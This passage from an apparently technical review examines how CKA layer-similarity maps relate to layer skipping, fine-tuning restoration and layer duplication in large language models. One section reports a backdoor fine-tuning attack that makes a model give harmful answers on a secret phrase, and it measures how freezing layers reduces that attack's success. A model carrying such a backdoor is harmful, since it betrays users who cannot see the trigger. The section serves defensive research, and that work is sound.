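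Tolerance to swapping is weaker evidence than it may seem. Let two neighbouring layers add $f_1$ and $f_2$ to the stream. In the normal order, the result is

$$h + f_1(h) + f_2\big(h+f_1(h)\big).$$

If $f_1(h)$ is small and $f_2$ is not very sensitive to it, the last term is close to $f_2(h)$. The reverse order then also gives about $h+f_1(h)+f_2(h)$. Swapping two layers with unrelated functions can therefore do little harm, because both still run. Replacing one layer with another, as Jacobs and colleagues did, is a stricter test because it removes one of the two functions.

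Csordás and colleagues ran school maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's output changed relative to its normal size. For each pair of skipped and later layers, they recorded the largest change over all tokens and problems, so that they would not miss a layer that matters for only a few tokens.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' outputs substantially, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on them. The second-half layers were still important for predicting the next token, but apart from some at the very top, they barely affected the predictions for later tokens. To see what the second half does, Csordás and colleagues applied the model's final readout to every layer. The predictions began to approach the final ones at about the depth where the layers stopped influencing later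 tokens.

This is evidence that the network has two functionally different parts. The first half combines information that later computations use, and the second half mostly refines the current prediction, with layers that depend little on one another. The boundary falls near the drop in relative update size described earlier, so the null model would also predict a heatmap edge in about the same place. However, Csordás and colleagues did not compare the boundary with CKA blocks, so the result does not show that a block's edge predicts where the boundary falls. If the second half does form a bright block, its layers are active but do not build on one another step by step.

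They also fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. A wide block in a deep model might therefore be a short computation done in many small steps, much as Tomar and colleagues propose for vision transformers.

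### Putting the original layers back after fine-tuning

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* uses CKA to predict the effect of undoing fine-tuning in some of a model's layers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data. The test restores a group of neighbouring layers to their weights from before fine-tuning and measures how much the loss on held-out text increases. The prediction is that the loss will increase most where the original model's CKA between neighbouring layers is lowest, which would be at the edge of a block.

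In five chat or instruction-tuned models, each fine-tuned on five datasets, the rank correlation between local CKA and the loss after restoration ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. So layers with bigger changes in CKA usually mattered more to the fine-tuned model. The CKA scores used only the last token of each text, so the first token could not dominate them.

These correlations are strong, but the layers are not independent data points. Each restored group overlaps with the next, and CKA also averages over neighbouring layers, so both curves are smooth. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, CKA drops mainly between layers 8 and 14 and changes little after layer 15. Any measure of importance that declines in later layers would correlate with such a curve. The relationship also does not hold for every language model. In the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has the same architecture but no chat training, the correlations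 were only −0.31 to 0.15.

A related experiment used the CKA scores to choose which layers to protect from a fine-tuning attack. In this attack, someone trains the model on examples that teach it to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appears. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, as judged by GPT-4, when five layers kept their original weights.

| Model | All layers trained | Five layers with the highest CKA frozen | Five layers with the lowest CKA frozen |
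|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |

Freezing the same number of layers had a larger effect where CKA was low, so in these models the heatmap predicts where fine-tuning makes its most important changes. The layers on either side of the change may still belong to the same stage, since layers that already make large updates may give fine-tuning more influence over the output.

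The paper's closest test of what a block edge does is an experiment that removes principal components during generation. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the top component at layer 12, where CKA is low, mostly changed the format of answers to multiple-choice science questions. When the top three were removed, the model assessed each option instead of going straight to a conclusion. The same removal at layers 6 and 20 did not affect the final answers. This suggests that something distinctive happens around layer 12, although the description of the effect comes from a case study of one model.

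### Running layers twice

David Ng (2026) made Qwen3.6-27B, the model with the bright square described at the start of this report, run a window of consecutive layers twice without retraining. Ng then measured the change in the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and repeated the test for many windows to map where duplication helps. Repeating the best window improved the score by 4.91%.

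A later analysis compared this map with the CKA division of the same model. Of the 25 windows with gains within 5% of the best, 13 lie entirely inside the "reasoning module" from layer 19 to layer 49, and two more overlap it. Most of the others start at layers 5 to 10 and end at layers 15 to 20, inside the preceding block or just across its edge. The analysis presents the concentration in the reasoning module as confirmation that CKA can find the windows worth duplicating.

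However, 13 out of 25 is weak evidence that the block predicts where duplication helps. The block is large, so many windows would fall inside it by chance. The best windows are mostly short, and 41% of all possible windows of 3 to 15 layers lie entirely within layers 19 to 49. If Ng tested windows at all positions equally, chance alone would put about ten of the 25 there. The best windows also overlap heavily. For example, layers 33 to 47 and layers 35 to 47 count as two successes but are almost the same intervention.

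A simpler explanation for why duplication works inside a block is that the layers' states are similar. On the second pass, the first layer of the window receives the output of the window's last layer. If that output is close to the first layer's normal input, the model should keep working. This explains why duplication might do little harm, but not why it would improve the answers. The cluster that starts at layers 5 to 10 shows that large gains also occur outside the supposed reasoning module.

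The comparison of Ng's map with the CKA division did not include duplicating layers 19 to 49 as a whole. One could test the block's edges by duplicating that window and others of the same length, each shifted by a few more layers. If the edges matter, the gain from duplication should fall when the window crosses them.
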